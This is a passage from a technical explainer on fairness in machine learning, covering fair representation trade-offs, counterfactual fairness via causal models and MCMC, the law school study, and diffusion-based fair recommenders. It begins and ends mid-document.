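Here l_Y measures how quickly the probability of repaying can change as the features change, and l_A measures the same for the probability of belonging to group 1. The bureau can reduce the bound by altering records less, but it cannot calculate the bound without some knowledge of l_Y.

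Cleaning the data can also make decisions less fair to individuals. Individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar people, but cleaning can move two similar applicants far apart. McNamara proved a limit on this effect. Suppose cleaning moves at most 3% of people by more than a distance ε, and a lender applies to the cleaned data a rule that would be individually fair on the original data. Then, in at most 6% of randomly chosen pairs, the two decisions differ by more than the original distance between the two people plus 2ε.

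Independence limits what a hostile user can do. The limit on the gap between groups' approval rates depends on how well someone can guess A on average, but the limit on the ratio of those rates depends on the single most revealing code. Suppose 1% of applicants share a code, and 90% of them belong to one of two equally sized groups. A lender that approves only applicants with this code accepts 1.8% of that group and 0.2% of the other. The gap is 1.6 percentage points, but one group's chance of approval is nine times the other's. A small limit on the gap therefore offers little protection when a lender or employer is very selective.

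In McNamara's experiments on the Adult and Broward County datasets, a larger fairness weight lowered the estimated caps on both measures but distorted the data more. The estimates for the ratio were noisier because they depended on one extreme value.

### Finding the best trade-off

Most methods produce a few points on the curve between usefulness and independence, without showing how far those points are from the best possible ones. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, derived a near-optimal curve by restricting the encoder to weighted sums of similarities to the training examples. Their encoder maximises

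(1 − λ) · Dep(Z, Y) − λ · Dep(Z, A),

with dependence measured by

Dep(Z, A) = Σ_j Σ_β Cov( Z_j, β(A) )²,

where j runs over the numbers in the code and β over a set of functions of A. This problem has an exact solution, which also determines how many numbers the code should have. Training by small steps, as adversarial methods do, has no such guarantee of reaching the best solution.

The exact solution depends on a simplified measure of dependence, which transforms A but not Z, whereas the HSIC transforms both. If A has only two values, Dep(Z, A) is zero whenever the groups have the same average code, a weaker condition than independence. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that the measure detects every kind of dependence if low-dimensional projections of the data are approximately normal, so the reliability of their curve depends on that assumption.

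*Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) uses structural properties of optimal fair representations to reduce computing the Pareto front to a small discrete problem, without choosing an encoder. The solution can serve as a benchmark for any method.

Fair sufficient representation learning, the method of Zhou and colleagues, looks for a representation that is both independent of A and sufficient, meaning that X adds nothing about Y once Z is known. Zhou and colleagues proved that, if Y and A do not overlap, a representation with both properties minimises their training objective whatever the weight α. The objective is

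−α · V(Z, Y) + (1 − α) · V(Z, A) + λ · D(Z, standard normal).

V is the distance covariance. It compares the distances between people's codes with the distances between their values of Y or A, and is zero exactly when the codes are independent of that variable. The last term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, which narrows the search, because any reversible transformation of a good representation would be equally fair and sufficient.

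Suppose a record has two independent standard normal features, x₁ and x₂. A depends only on x₁, and Y depends on the combination 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. The best fair linear representation removes x₁ and keeps x₂. It retains 64% of the variance in the combination that Y depends on, and loses the other 36% because the representation must be independent of A.

### New populations and new tasks

Lechner and colleagues call the attempt to guarantee fairness for users and tasks that the data owner cannot foresee "basically a futile effort".

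Demographic parity can fail when the population changes. A code might be "high" for half of each group at one bank, but for 80% of applicants from one group and 40% from the other at another bank. Approving applicants with the "high" code would then create a 40-point gap in approval rates at the second bank. Lechner and colleagues proved that any rule that approves some people and rejects others has this weakness. Parity fails completely in a population where the rule approves every member of one group and rejects every member of the other.

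One of their illustrations is misleading. They describe a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants from those groups, and suggest that the different ratio breaks parity. But by their own definition, parity compares approval rates within each group, so a change in group sizes alone doesn't break it. Parity can fail when the applicants within a group differ from the people in that group in the training set.

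The proof also uses an extreme population. If the share of each group with codes in any given set changes by at most 3 percentage points, the gap can grow by at most 6 points. Lechner and colleagues leave quantitative limits of this kind to future work.

If the population stays the same, parity carries over to every new task, because it involves only Z and A. Equalized odds may not carry over, because it also involves Y, which changes with the task. Suppose that in a new task the qualified people are exactly those coded "high" in one group and those coded "low" in the other. A user who approves everyone coded "high" accepts all the qualified people in the first group and none in the second, although the approval rates are equal.

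Equalized odds is easy to guarantee for one known task. If the task is to predict loan repayment, for example, the data owner can release a code that records only whether a person would repay. But Lechner and colleagues proved that no representation can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks and also allow perfect predictions in both, unless the groups have equal base rates in each task.

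For the proof, suppose the tasks are to predict loan repayment and insurance claims. In each group, let t be the share of people who both repay and claim, s the share who only repay, u the share who only claim, and v the share who do neither. A user could approve loans with the perfect predictor of claims, and equalized odds would then require the ratios t : s and u : v to be the same in both groups. Likewise, using the perfect predictor of repayment for insurance would require t : u and s : v to be the same in both groups. All four shares are then the same in both groups, so the base rates are equal.

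The published theorem omits an exception for a second task that reverses the first, such as predicting default instead of repayment. In that case, t and v are zero and the ratios do not limit the base rates. The theorem also requires perfect accuracy, though few real outcomes are perfectly predictable. *Fair Representation* (2021) therefore offers approximate guarantees for several group criteria on unknown tasks. These guarantees become exact only when base rates are equal.

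Predictive rate parity, which requires that people who receive the same decision have the same chance of a positive outcome in both groups, is even harder to guarantee. Any user of the representation can approve everyone. If the groups' base rates of repayment are 50% and 30%, the approved people then repay at those different rates.

| Criterion, guaranteed against every user | One known task and population | New task, same population | New population |
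|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Possible | Still holds | Can fail |
| Equalized odds | Possible with labels | Can fail | Can fail |
| Predictive rate parity | Only if base rates are equal | Only if base rates are equal | Only if base rates are equal |

Deleting suspicious features one by one doesn't solve the problem either. In a twelve-person example by Lechner and colleagues, a model wrongly approves one person in each group. Adding a feature that is unrelated to both group and outcome corrects only one of these mistakes, so the error rates become unequal.

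### The Pokémon Theorem

An auditor who checks many criteria instead of one still cannot establish that two groups have the same distribution. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves this for any finite list of criteria.

Each criterion on the list takes some function of a person's data and requires its average to be the same in both groups. The proof represents each group's distribution as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space, with δ as the difference between the two vectors. Each criterion measures the component of δ in one direction, and the groups satisfy it if that component is zero. If they satisfy every criterion on the list, δ is perpendicular to all those directions. But δ is zero only if the distributions are identical, so if they differ, a criterion that points along δ detects a difference between the groups. The size of that difference is the maximum mean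 discrepancy.

For example, suppose everyone in group 0 has a code of −1 or 1, in equal numbers. In group 1, three quarters have a code of 0, an eighth have −2 and an eighth have 2. Both distributions are symmetric, with the same mean and variance. A user who approves everyone with a positive code still approves 50% of group 0 and 12.5% of group 1.

The theorem is less discouraging than its name suggests, because it concerns the whole distribution of the data and simpler objects need fewer checks. Comparing approval rates is enough to verify parity for one yes-or-no decision, and a representation with k possible codes needs only k − 1 comparisons. Choosing criteria well also helps in practice. With the best two criteria, the remaining difference on COMPAS was too small to measure.

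A second result concerns representations directly. When base rates differ, a representation that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds for every user contains no information about the outcome. With base rates of 50% and 30%, let a be the share of people with some code among those who would repay, and b the share among those who would not. Equalized odds makes a and b the same in both groups. Parity then requires

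0.5a + 0.5b = 0.3a + 0.7b,

which gives a = b. Every code is equally common among people who would repay and people who would not, so none of them helps a lender.

Codes can still be predictive after group information is removed, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that they can't. The lender who approves 40% of both groups satisfies parity and can be right about 90% of each group. The codes become useless only when equalized odds is also required.

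Matsui Smola and Smola also proved how much unfairness useful predictions require. For a yes-or-no decision,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (parity gap + odds gap) / |p₀ − p₁|.

Within each group, TPR and FPR are the approval rates among people with positive and negative outcomes, respectively. The odds gap is the larger of the two differences in these rates between groups. A perfect predictor has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%, so if the groups' base rates are 20 points apart, its parity gap and odds gap must add up to at least 20 points. Replacing a random half of its predictions with a fixed answer halves both the parity gap and the predictive value, while the odds gap stays at zero.

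They compared this limit with adversarial, variational and prototype encoders on Adult, COMPAS and Californian income data. Most results were well below it, so these methods gave up more predictive value than the theorem requires. A linear program that set separate randomized thresholds for each group reached the limit over part of the range, but it requires each person's A at decision time. The analysis covers two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and leaves out individual and causal definitions of fairness.

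## What is counterfactual fairness?

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus et al., 2017) proposed a criterion that compares each person with who they would have been if their protected attribute A had been different. No dataset records this counterfactual version of a person, so the comparison requires a causal model to calculate it.

### Causal models

A causal model, in the form that Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three parts:

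- The observed variables are A and X, and sometimes Y.
- The background variables U are unobserved factors that no variable in the model causes. They have a probability distribution.
- Each observed variable has a structural equation, which computes it from its direct causes and some of the background variables.

A structural equation has a direction. X = A + U means that A and U together produce X. Changing A therefore changes X, but changing X does not change A, even though algebra would let us write A = X − U. We can draw the equations as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and this graph must contain no loops. The descendants of A are all the variables we can reach from A by following the arrows.

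Observing A is different from setting it. Suppose half of a population grew up in the city and half in the country, and that 80% of the city people but only 20% of the country people belong to group 1. A city upbringing adds 10 points to an income score, and belonging to group 1 adds 1 point. Members of group 1 then average 9 points and members of group 0 average 2, a gap of 7. If we could set A to 1 for everyone without changing where they grew up, the average would be 6, and if we set it to 0, the average would be 5, so membership itself accounts for only 1 of the 7 points.

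Setting A means replacing its equation with a constant, which cuts its link to upbringing. Pearl writes P(Y | A = a) for the distribution of Y when we observe that A = a, and P(Y | do(A = a)) for its distribution when we set A to a. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus et al., 2018) makes the same distinction with a linear model. Setting A is a calculation within the model, though researchers dispute what it would mean to set a person's race.

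### Calculating a counterfactual

Suppose the structural equation is X = A + U, and an applicant has A = 1 and X = 3. To find what her X would have been with A = 0, we take three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the background variables from what we know about her. Here U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Action: replace the equation for A with A = 0.
3. Prediction: recompute everything else with her own U. Her X would have been 0 + 2 = 2.

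The first step, abduction, makes the result specific to her. Without it, setting A to 0 would give the population average of X under that change, regardless of her own record. If her record does not determine U exactly, abduction gives a probability distribution for U, and the counterfactual is also a distribution.

### The definition

A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every record (x, a), every prediction y and every other possible value a′ of the protected attribute,

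P( Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a ).

The subscript is the value we set A to. Both sides condition on the person's actual record, because that record is the evidence about her U. The equation means that, given that record, her prediction would have the same distribution if her protected attribute had been different.

The predictor Ŷ = X fails this test because the applicant's prediction would drop from 3 to 2. The predictor Ŷ = X − A passes because it gives 2 in both cases. So omitting A from a predictor is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness.

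Kusner and colleagues stress that the definition compares predictions for the same person under different values of A, with U held fixed, rather than predictions for different people who have the same features. Among applicants with X = 3, for example, the predictor X − A gives 2 to members of group 1 and 3 to members of group 0. This difference reflects their U, which is 2 in group 1 and 3 in group 0, and is not a penalty for belonging to group 1.

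### Why averages are not enough

A weaker criterion would require only that the approval rate be the same whether A is set to 1 or 0 for everyone. It needs fewer assumptions, but Kusner and colleagues object that it allows a system to discriminate strongly in favour of half the people and against the other half.

In an example adapted from Loftus and colleagues, a bank has two branches. One approves only members of group 1, and the other approves only members of group 0. Half of each group goes to each branch, and A has no effect on the choice of branch. The bank approves 50% of both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity, and its approval rate would still be 50% if everyone belonged to group 1. But every applicant would have received the opposite decision if they had belonged to the other group. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a way to measure this using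 the share of rejected people who would have been approved and the share of approved people who would have been rejected. Both shares are 100% for this bank.

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from university admissions. A university could satisfy demographic parity by admitting only the women who had faced the fewest barriers, which would not help the other women. Counterfactual fairness requires the university to correct for the barriers each applicant faced.

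However, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that if the equation in the formal definition compares probabilities, it still averages over everyone who shares a record. If the bank's records do not include the branch, each applicant's chance of approval is 50% with either value of A, and the bank passes. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter definition, which requires the actual and counterfactual predictions to be equal with probability 1, but preferred the original. Silva (2024), one of the inventors of the criterion, argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the two definitions differ only in cases of no practical use. They agree for any rule that always gives the same prediction for the same A and X, because the actual prediction is then a single number, and the counterfactual prediction can have the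 same distribution only if it is certain to be that number.

### Why the background variables make a fair representation

Kusner and colleagues proved that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not descendants of A. Let W be such a variable, and fix the background variables at some value u. The equation for W does not contain A, and neither do the equations for any of its causes, because otherwise W would be a descendant of A. Replacing the equation for A therefore leaves W unchanged:

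W_{A←a}(u) = W_{A←a′}(u).

This holds for every u, so it holds for any distribution of U that abduction produces. Any prediction g(W) is therefore also the same in both cases.

Nothing in the model causes the background variables U, so they are not descendants of A, and any prediction g(U) is counterfactually fair. This is the causal counterpart of the guarantee that any prediction from Z alone satisfies demographic parity when Z is independent of A. A data owner who could recover U could release it as the representation, and any model that later users fit to U alone would be counterfactually fair.

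Deleting every descendant of A would also satisfy the criterion, but it could remove nearly everything useful. School grades, for instance, may depend on both a person's race and her ability. Using U keeps the part of the grades that A did not cause. Silva describes the criterion as a filter on information. It does not require a predictor to perform well, so even a coin flip satisfies it.

He also suggests giving the predictor the values that X would take under every possible A, which avoids having to interpret U. Suppose two applicants both score 70 on a test, and only the first has a disability that lowers scores by 10 points. The first applicant's two possible scores are 70 and 80, and the second's are 60 and 70. A predictor that averages each applicant's possible scores gives them 75 and 65, so the applicant who scored 70 despite the disability ranks higher.

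### The red car

In Kusner and colleagues' best-known example, a car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive driving (U) causes accidents (Y) and also makes people prefer red cars (X). Members of one racial group (A) are more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If we treat colour as a number that measures how red a car is, the equations are

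X = αA + βU and Y = γU,

with A and U independent. An insurer that leaves out race and fits a linear regression of Y on X alone gets the slope

λ = βγ·Var(U) / ( α²·Var(A) + β²·Var(U) ).

Changing a driver's race changes X by α, so the prediction changes by λα. Suppose α, β and γ are all 1, the variance of U is 1, and the two groups are equally large, so the variance of A is ¼. The slope λ is then 0.8, so two equally aggressive drivers of different races get predictions that differ by 0.8, although their accident risk is the same.

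If the insurer includes race, the regression becomes

Ŷ = (γ/β)·X − (αγ/β)·A = γU.

The term with A cancels exactly the part of the car's colour that race explains. With the numbers above, Ŷ = X − A, which recovers the driver's aggressiveness. Including race in the regression removes the unfairness caused by leaving it out and also makes the regression more accurate.

The cancellation works because race does not affect accidents. In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a university predicts graduates' later success, and social discrimination makes success depend directly on gender: Y = γU + ηA. A regression on X and A reproduces Y exactly, including ηA, so changing a graduate's gender changes the prediction by η. To be counterfactually fair, the university has to predict from U alone.

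Counterfactual fairness can therefore rule out a perfect predictor, which always satisfies equalized odds. Suppose a prejudiced employer refuses to hire qualified members of one group, and some of them default on loans because they have no job. A lender that predicted every default correctly would penalize them for the employer's prejudice. Kusner and colleagues conclude that when the protected attribute A causes the outcome Y, the lender should predict the part of Y that A did not cause, even though some of its predictions will then differ from actual outcomes. Silva acknowledges the concern that an applicant may gain little from a loan if she still faces the same obstacles afterwards, and suggests that public funds or charities share the cost of failure.

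### Three levels of assumption

The red car equations let the insurer calculate U exactly. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three ways to build a fair predictor, each with stronger assumptions than the last:

- Level 1 uses only observed variables that are not descendants of A. It requires knowing which variables A affects, but no equations. Often few or no features qualify, as in the law school data that Kusner and colleagues studied.
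- Level 2 adds unobserved causes, such as a student's knowledge, and assumes a probability distribution for each feature given its causes. The predictor then uses the distribution of the hidden cause given the person's record.
- Level 3 assumes deterministic equations with error terms, such as X = f(A) + U. Subtracting f(A) from X gives the error term, which goes into the predictor. This extracts the most information.

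*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) starts from the same lemma as Level 1 but addresses cases where researchers know only part of the causal graph.

At Level 2, the lemma covers U itself, but a lender has only an estimate of U, computed from A and X. Suppose X = A + U + noise, with U and the noise both standard normal. For an applicant with A = 1 and X = 3, the best estimate of U is half of the remainder, (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If her noise would have been the same in the other group, her X would have been 2 and the estimate would still be 1. But *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) draws new noise for the counterfactual, because noise represents outside disturbances, such as a neighbour who distracts a student from her homework. With new noise, the applicant's X would average 1 and the estimate would average only 0.5, so a prediction equal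 to the estimate would not be counterfactually fair.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, proved that this problem can be so severe that the only fair policy is a lottery in which all applicants have the same chance. In their example, a college knows only each applicant's race and test score, race affects the score, and an applicant with any given score might have had any score in the other group. Some applicants have the highest chance of admission, and fairness requires that chance to equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does, so everyone in the other group must have the maximum chance too. The same argument in reverse extends this to everyone in the first group. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race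 had no effect on age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

The result does not hold if race shifts every score by the same constant, because the college can then set admission thresholds that differ by that constant. An additive model at Level 3 assumes such a shift. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare, since race probably affects people's scores in different and complicated ways. How much information a counterfactually fair predictor can use therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how A affects individuals.

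### Forbidding only some paths

Counterfactual fairness forbids A from affecting the prediction in any way, but some effects may be acceptable. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. Individual departments admitted men and women at similar rates, but women applied more often to the most selective ones. If we regard the choice of department as free, the path from gender through department to admission is fair, and only a direct effect of gender would be unfair. Loftus and colleagues note that regarding the choice as free is a value judgement, because upbringing and a lack of role models also influence it.

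Path-specific counterfactual fairness requires that the prediction stay the same when A changes along the forbidden paths and keeps its actual value along the others. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that this criterion is ordinary counterfactual fairness when every path is forbidden.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, achieve this by correcting only the unfair links. Suppose employers discriminate in favour of group 1, so that salary = 2A + U₁. Savings depend on salary and on a habit that differs between the groups, so savings = A + salary + U₂. A lender considers the habit a free choice and scores applicants by adding salary and savings. An applicant from group 1 with a salary of 5 and savings of 8 scores 13, and has U₁ = 3 and U₂ = 2. Setting A to 0 in the salary equation alone lowers her salary to 3 and her savings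 to 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, so her corrected score is 9. This removes the effect of discrimination from both her salary and her savings but keeps the effect of the habit. Setting A to 0 everywhere would remove both effects and give a score of 8.

A test of the total effect of A can also miss two effects that cancel out. In an example by Plečko and Bareinboim, women perform one unit better than men at a company, and salaries follow performance, but a biased executive adds one unit to men's salaries. Each woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so the salaries satisfy counterfactual fairness despite the direct discrimination. Silva replies that the criterion is a guide for building predictors, whereas the example uses it to audit an existing outcome. He adds that someone who considers performance a fair basis for pay can use a path-specific version that allows A to affect pay through performance.

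Some differences between groups are not effects of A. In the income example, 6 of the 7 points came from upbringing, which influenced both group membership and income. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses a scheme by Zhang and Bareinboim that separates such spurious effects from the direct and indirect effects of A. Counterfactual fairness allows a predictor to use upbringing because it is a cause of A, not a descendant. Kusner and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this unfair should also protect the cause, such as the mother's race when race is protected. Plečko and Bareinboim read this as a requirement to measure and include all causes of A, which would rarely be possible. Silva replies that it was never a requirement, but accepts that the original wording was confusing.

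Some path-specific effects cannot be calculated from the data and the graph alone. *PC-Fairness* (2019) derives upper and lower bounds on these effects.

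## How do Markov chains recover the hidden variables that counterfactual fairness needs?

A prediction that uses only the background variables U is counterfactually fair, but nobody's record contains U. We have to infer it from the features X and the protected attribute A. In the red car example, a subtraction was enough. In many other models, several values of U could have produced the same record, and we need the probability of each. If U is independent of A, Bayes' rule gives

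p(u | x, a) = p(x | u, a) · p(u) / p(x | a).

The causal model gives both factors in the numerator. The denominator is an average over every possible u and usually has no closed form. A computer can approximate it for one hidden variable by trying 100 values, but for ten hidden variables, a grid with 100 values per variable would have 10²⁰ points.

### One accept-or-reject step

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next value depends only on the current one, as in a board game where each move depends only on the current square and the dice. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) builds a chain that visits each possible value of U in proportion to its probability. The visited values are then a sample from the distribution we want.

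Suppose the hidden variable is a student's knowledge, K, which has a standard normal distribution. The number of test questions she answers correctly follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts. Its mean is 8 · exp(K/2) in group 0 and 6 · exp(K/2) in group 1. A student in group 1 answers 9 questions correctly, and the chain for her is currently at K = 0.5. One step goes as follows:

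1. Propose a nearby value at random, say K = 1.0.
2. Compare the two values. Before we see her score, 1.0 is 0.69 times as probable as 0.5. The chance of exactly 9 correct answers is 12.6% if K = 1.0 and 11.9% if K = 0.5, a ratio of 1.06. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.73.
3. Move if this number is at least 1. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to it. Here the chain moves to 1.0 with probability 73%. If it stays, it counts 0.5 a second time.

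The step never uses the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the same for both values and cancels in the ratio.

The value 0.5 is about 1.37 times as probable as 1.0. Suppose the chain has made 137 visits to 0.5 for every 100 visits to 1.0, and is equally likely from either value to propose moving to the other. It accepts 73% of the proposals from 0.5 to 1.0 and all of those from 1.0 to 0.5. Since 137 × 0.73 is about 100, the moves in the two directions balance, and the proportions stay correct.

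After many steps, the average for this student settles at about 0.5. For a student in group 0 with the same score, it would be about 0.1, because in that group the same knowledge leads to more correct answers. The early values depend on where the chain started, so analysts discard them. Successive values also resemble each other, so a chain needs many steps to give a precise average.

### The FairLearning algorithm

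Kusner and colleagues built this sampling into a training procedure called FairLearning. It takes a dataset and a causal model as given:

1. For each person, draw m samples of U from p(u | x, a).
2. Replace the person's record with m copies, each with the same outcome y and a different sample of U.
3. Train an ordinary predictor on the enlarged dataset, using only U and any features that are not descendants of A.
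4. For a new person, sample U in the same way, make a prediction from each sample and report the average.

If a student's samples of U are 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 and the trained predictor is 0.4 · U, the three predictions are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.40, and the reported prediction is their mean, 0.20. The outcome may be used to fit the causal model, but it must not be used to infer U for the training samples, because it will not be available for new people.

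The last step has a weakness because the average depends on how precisely U can be inferred from the record, which can differ between groups. Suppose X = A + U + noise, where U has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 1 in group 0 and 3 in group 1. The best estimate of U is then half of X − A in group 0 but a quarter in group 1. A student in group 0 with U = 1 and no noise has X = 1 and an estimate of 0.5. In group 1, she would have X = 2 and an estimate of 0.25.

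Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over an uncertain U can leave the prediction dependent on A, but they describe this as a difference between people rather than a change for one person. In this example, the reported prediction does change for the same student. Running the chain longer would not prevent this, because both estimates are already exact.

### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tested the approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted first-year grades from grades before law school (GPA) and entrance exam scores (LSAT), with race and sex as the protected attributes. They believed that race and sex affect all three measures, which left no observed feature for a Level 1 predictor, since it uses only features that the protected attributes do not affect.

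Their Level 2 model has one hidden variable, knowledge (K):

K ~ Normal(0, 1)

GPA ~ Normal( b₁ + w₁ · K + race and sex terms, σ )

LSAT ~ Poisson( exp( b₂ + w₂ · K + race and sex terms ) )

First-year grade ~ Normal( w₃ · K + race and sex terms, 1 )

Because of the Poisson line, K has no simple formula given a student's scores, so Kusner and colleagues estimated it in Stan, a statistical modeling language that runs MCMC automatically. Their simpler Level 3 model predicts GPA and LSAT from race and sex with linear regressions and keeps the residuals, the part of each score that the regression does not explain. It then uses the residuals to predict first-year grades.

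They trained on 80% of the students and measured the root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical size of the prediction error, on the rest:

| Predictor | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Latent knowledge | K | 0.929 |
| Residuals | GPA and LSAT residuals | 0.918 |

*Fair ML Causal Inference*, a replication project, reports reproducing these errors.

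Whether the loss of accuracy is small, as Kusner and colleagues call it, depends on the comparison. According to the documentation of AIF360, a software library for fairness research, the grades are standardised, so predicting the average for everyone would give an error of about 1. If that error is exactly 1, the full model explains 24% of the variance in grades, while the fair predictor based on residuals explains 16% and the one based on latent knowledge explains 14%. The fair predictors would therefore explain at least a third less of the variance than the full model.

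### What the fairness check assumes

To check fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the Level 2 model was true and fitted it to the data. They then generated students with their actual race and sex, and again with a different race or sex, and compared the distributions of predicted grades. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions, and shifted the unaware model's by less. Changing sex shifted neither much, because sex had almost no effect on GPA or LSAT scores in the fitted model. The weights for GPA were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and the weights for the LSAT were 1.1 for both.

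This test can show that the two baselines are unfair if the causal model is right, but not that the model is right. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers usually assess causal methods on simulations that satisfy the method's assumptions, and that validating the causal model is a separate step. This reasonably defends the algorithm, but a law school would still need to validate the model to know whether its own predictions are fair. In *When Worlds Collide*, the same team writes that nobody can validate all of a model's causal implications without further assumptions, and proposes combining several competing models instead.

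The comparison also covers only whole distributions, which can match even if every individual prediction changes, as with the bank whose two branches each approve a different group.

Calling the hidden variable K "knowledge" is a further assumption, because K is whatever the three scores have in common after the model accounts for race and sex, which could include family income or private tutoring. The problem is more obvious in Kusner and colleagues' second application, to 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014. They inferred a hidden variable called "criminality", independent of race, from whether police arrested, searched, frisked or used force on a man and whether he had a weapon. Most of these facts describe what the police did. They do not claim a solid theoretical basis for this model and present it only as an illustration.

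The residual method also depends on its regressions. Chakraborti, Patra and Noble (2019) argue in *Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning* that race and sex can interact. For instance, women from some communities may be less free to travel to a library in the evening. Suppose this lowers GPA by 0.4 for women in group 1 and affects nobody else, and that the four combinations of race and sex are equally common. A regression with separate terms for race and sex leaves average residuals of −0.1 for women in group 1 and men in group 0, and +0.1 for everyone else. These residuals are uncorrelated with race and with sex, but they still carry information about the combination of the two.

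Chakraborti and colleagues propose a neural network to remove such effects, but their evidence for it is unconvincing. Their results table reprints three of the law school RMSEs as "accuracy" and lists 0.937 for the new method. If that number is also an RMSE, the new method was the least accurate of the four.

### MCMC or an encoder?

The encoder of a variational autoencoder also estimates hidden variables from a record. Once trained, it needs only one pass through a network for each person, whereas Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) has to run a new chain. But the encoder can output only distributions of a fixed shape, usually normal, and it uses the same network weights for everyone. MCMC has neither restriction and approaches the exact distribution as the chain gets longer, although this can take impractically long when there are many hidden variables or several separate regions of high probability.

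A fairness claim that uses MCMC depends on the causal model and on a sampling error that more computing can reduce. With an encoder, the claim also depends on the network's accuracy. If the encoder is less accurate for one group, its errors can bring information about A back into the estimate of U. A data owner could check for this by running MCMC on a sample of people from each group and comparing the results with the encoder's estimates.

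In *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023) build a representation from the inferred hidden variables U and the average of a person's actual features and the features she would have had in the other group. They prove that any predictor that uses only this representation is perfectly counterfactually fair, because the average is the same whichever group she starts from.

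They tested this on the law school data with gender as the only protected attribute, using an encoder to infer U and a decoder to generate the counterfactual features. They then measured the average change in the predicted grade when a student's gender changed. By the theorem, this change should be zero, but it was 0.066 under one assumed causal graph and 0.108 under another, compared with about 0.13 for a predictor with no fairness constraint. On the Adult data, the method reduced the effect much more, from about 0.23 to less than 0.02.

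The proof requires a person's actual and counterfactual records to lead back to the same U, which a learned encoder does not ensure. Zuo and colleagues also compared their method with a predictor that uses only U and features that gender does not affect. Based on the theory, they took gender's effect on this predictor's output to be zero, although the predictor relies on the same kind of encoder.

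### Diffusion models

A diffusion model uses Markov chains to generate data instead of inferring hidden variables. The first chain gradually turns a real record into noise:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε, with ε standard normal.

With β = 0.19, for example, a film rating of 5 becomes 4.5 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.44. After many steps, almost nothing of the original is left. A neural network learns to predict the noise in x_t by minimising

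‖ ε − ε_θ(x_t, t) ‖².

The model generates data by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each step. These steps form a second Markov chain.

*DifFaiRec* (Jiang and Fan, 2024) uses diffusion to recommend films and music. The model represents each group by a typical list of ratings, such as the group's average. When it reconstructs a man's ratings, it takes the women's list as input, and vice versa. An attention mechanism combines this list with the user's own ratings to produce what Jiang and Fan call a counterfactual user.

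On a dataset of a million film ratings, the model's average error differed between men and women by 0.019 or 0.020, depending on how it built the group lists. The gap was 0.022 for the best competing method and 0.052 for an ordinary diffusion recommender. The model was also slightly more accurate than either, but its gap rose to 0.051 when Jiang and Fan removed 90% of the women from the data.

Their argument for fairness is weak. They say that a counterfactual user belongs to both groups at once, so the result is ideally independent of the protected attribute. But every man gets the women's list and every woman gets the men's, so the network can infer the user's group from the list. The training loss rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't penalize using this information. The method also has no causal model of how a person's tastes would differ if they belonged to the other group.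 The experiments show similar accuracy for the two groups, which is a different property from counterfactual fairness.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating topology biases in Graph Diffusion via Counterfactual Intervention*, generate artificial social networks. In real networks, people often form links with others of the same sex or race, and a diffusion model can copy or amplify this pattern. Their method, FairGDiff, asks whether two people would still be linked if they had differed on the protected attribute instead of sharing it, or the reverse. To answer, it looks for the pair with the most similar other features and the opposite status. For two women, this would be a similar woman and man. A learned function then predicts the links of a counterfactual network, and the diffusion model trains on both networks:

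L = γ₁ · L_factual + γ₂ · L_counterfactual

The researchers trained classifiers on the generated networks. On data about basketball players, with race as the protected attribute, FairGDiff reduced the parity gap from 6.7 percentage points with ordinary diffusion to 1.8, while accuracy stayed at about 68%. On two regional parts of a Slovak social network, the gap was already about 2.4 points and fell to 1.9 and 1.6. When the classifiers instead used representations learned without labels from the basketball network, the gap fell from 22.8 to 2.9 points, but accuracy fell from 64.8% to 59.4%.

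FairGDiff assumes that people's other features are independent of the protected attribute A, so none of them is a proxy for it. If some are proxies, they can carry information about A into the counterfactual network. The matching step also compares different people instead of the same person under a different value of A. As with DifFaiRec, all the fairness results compare groups.

### Fair decisions over time

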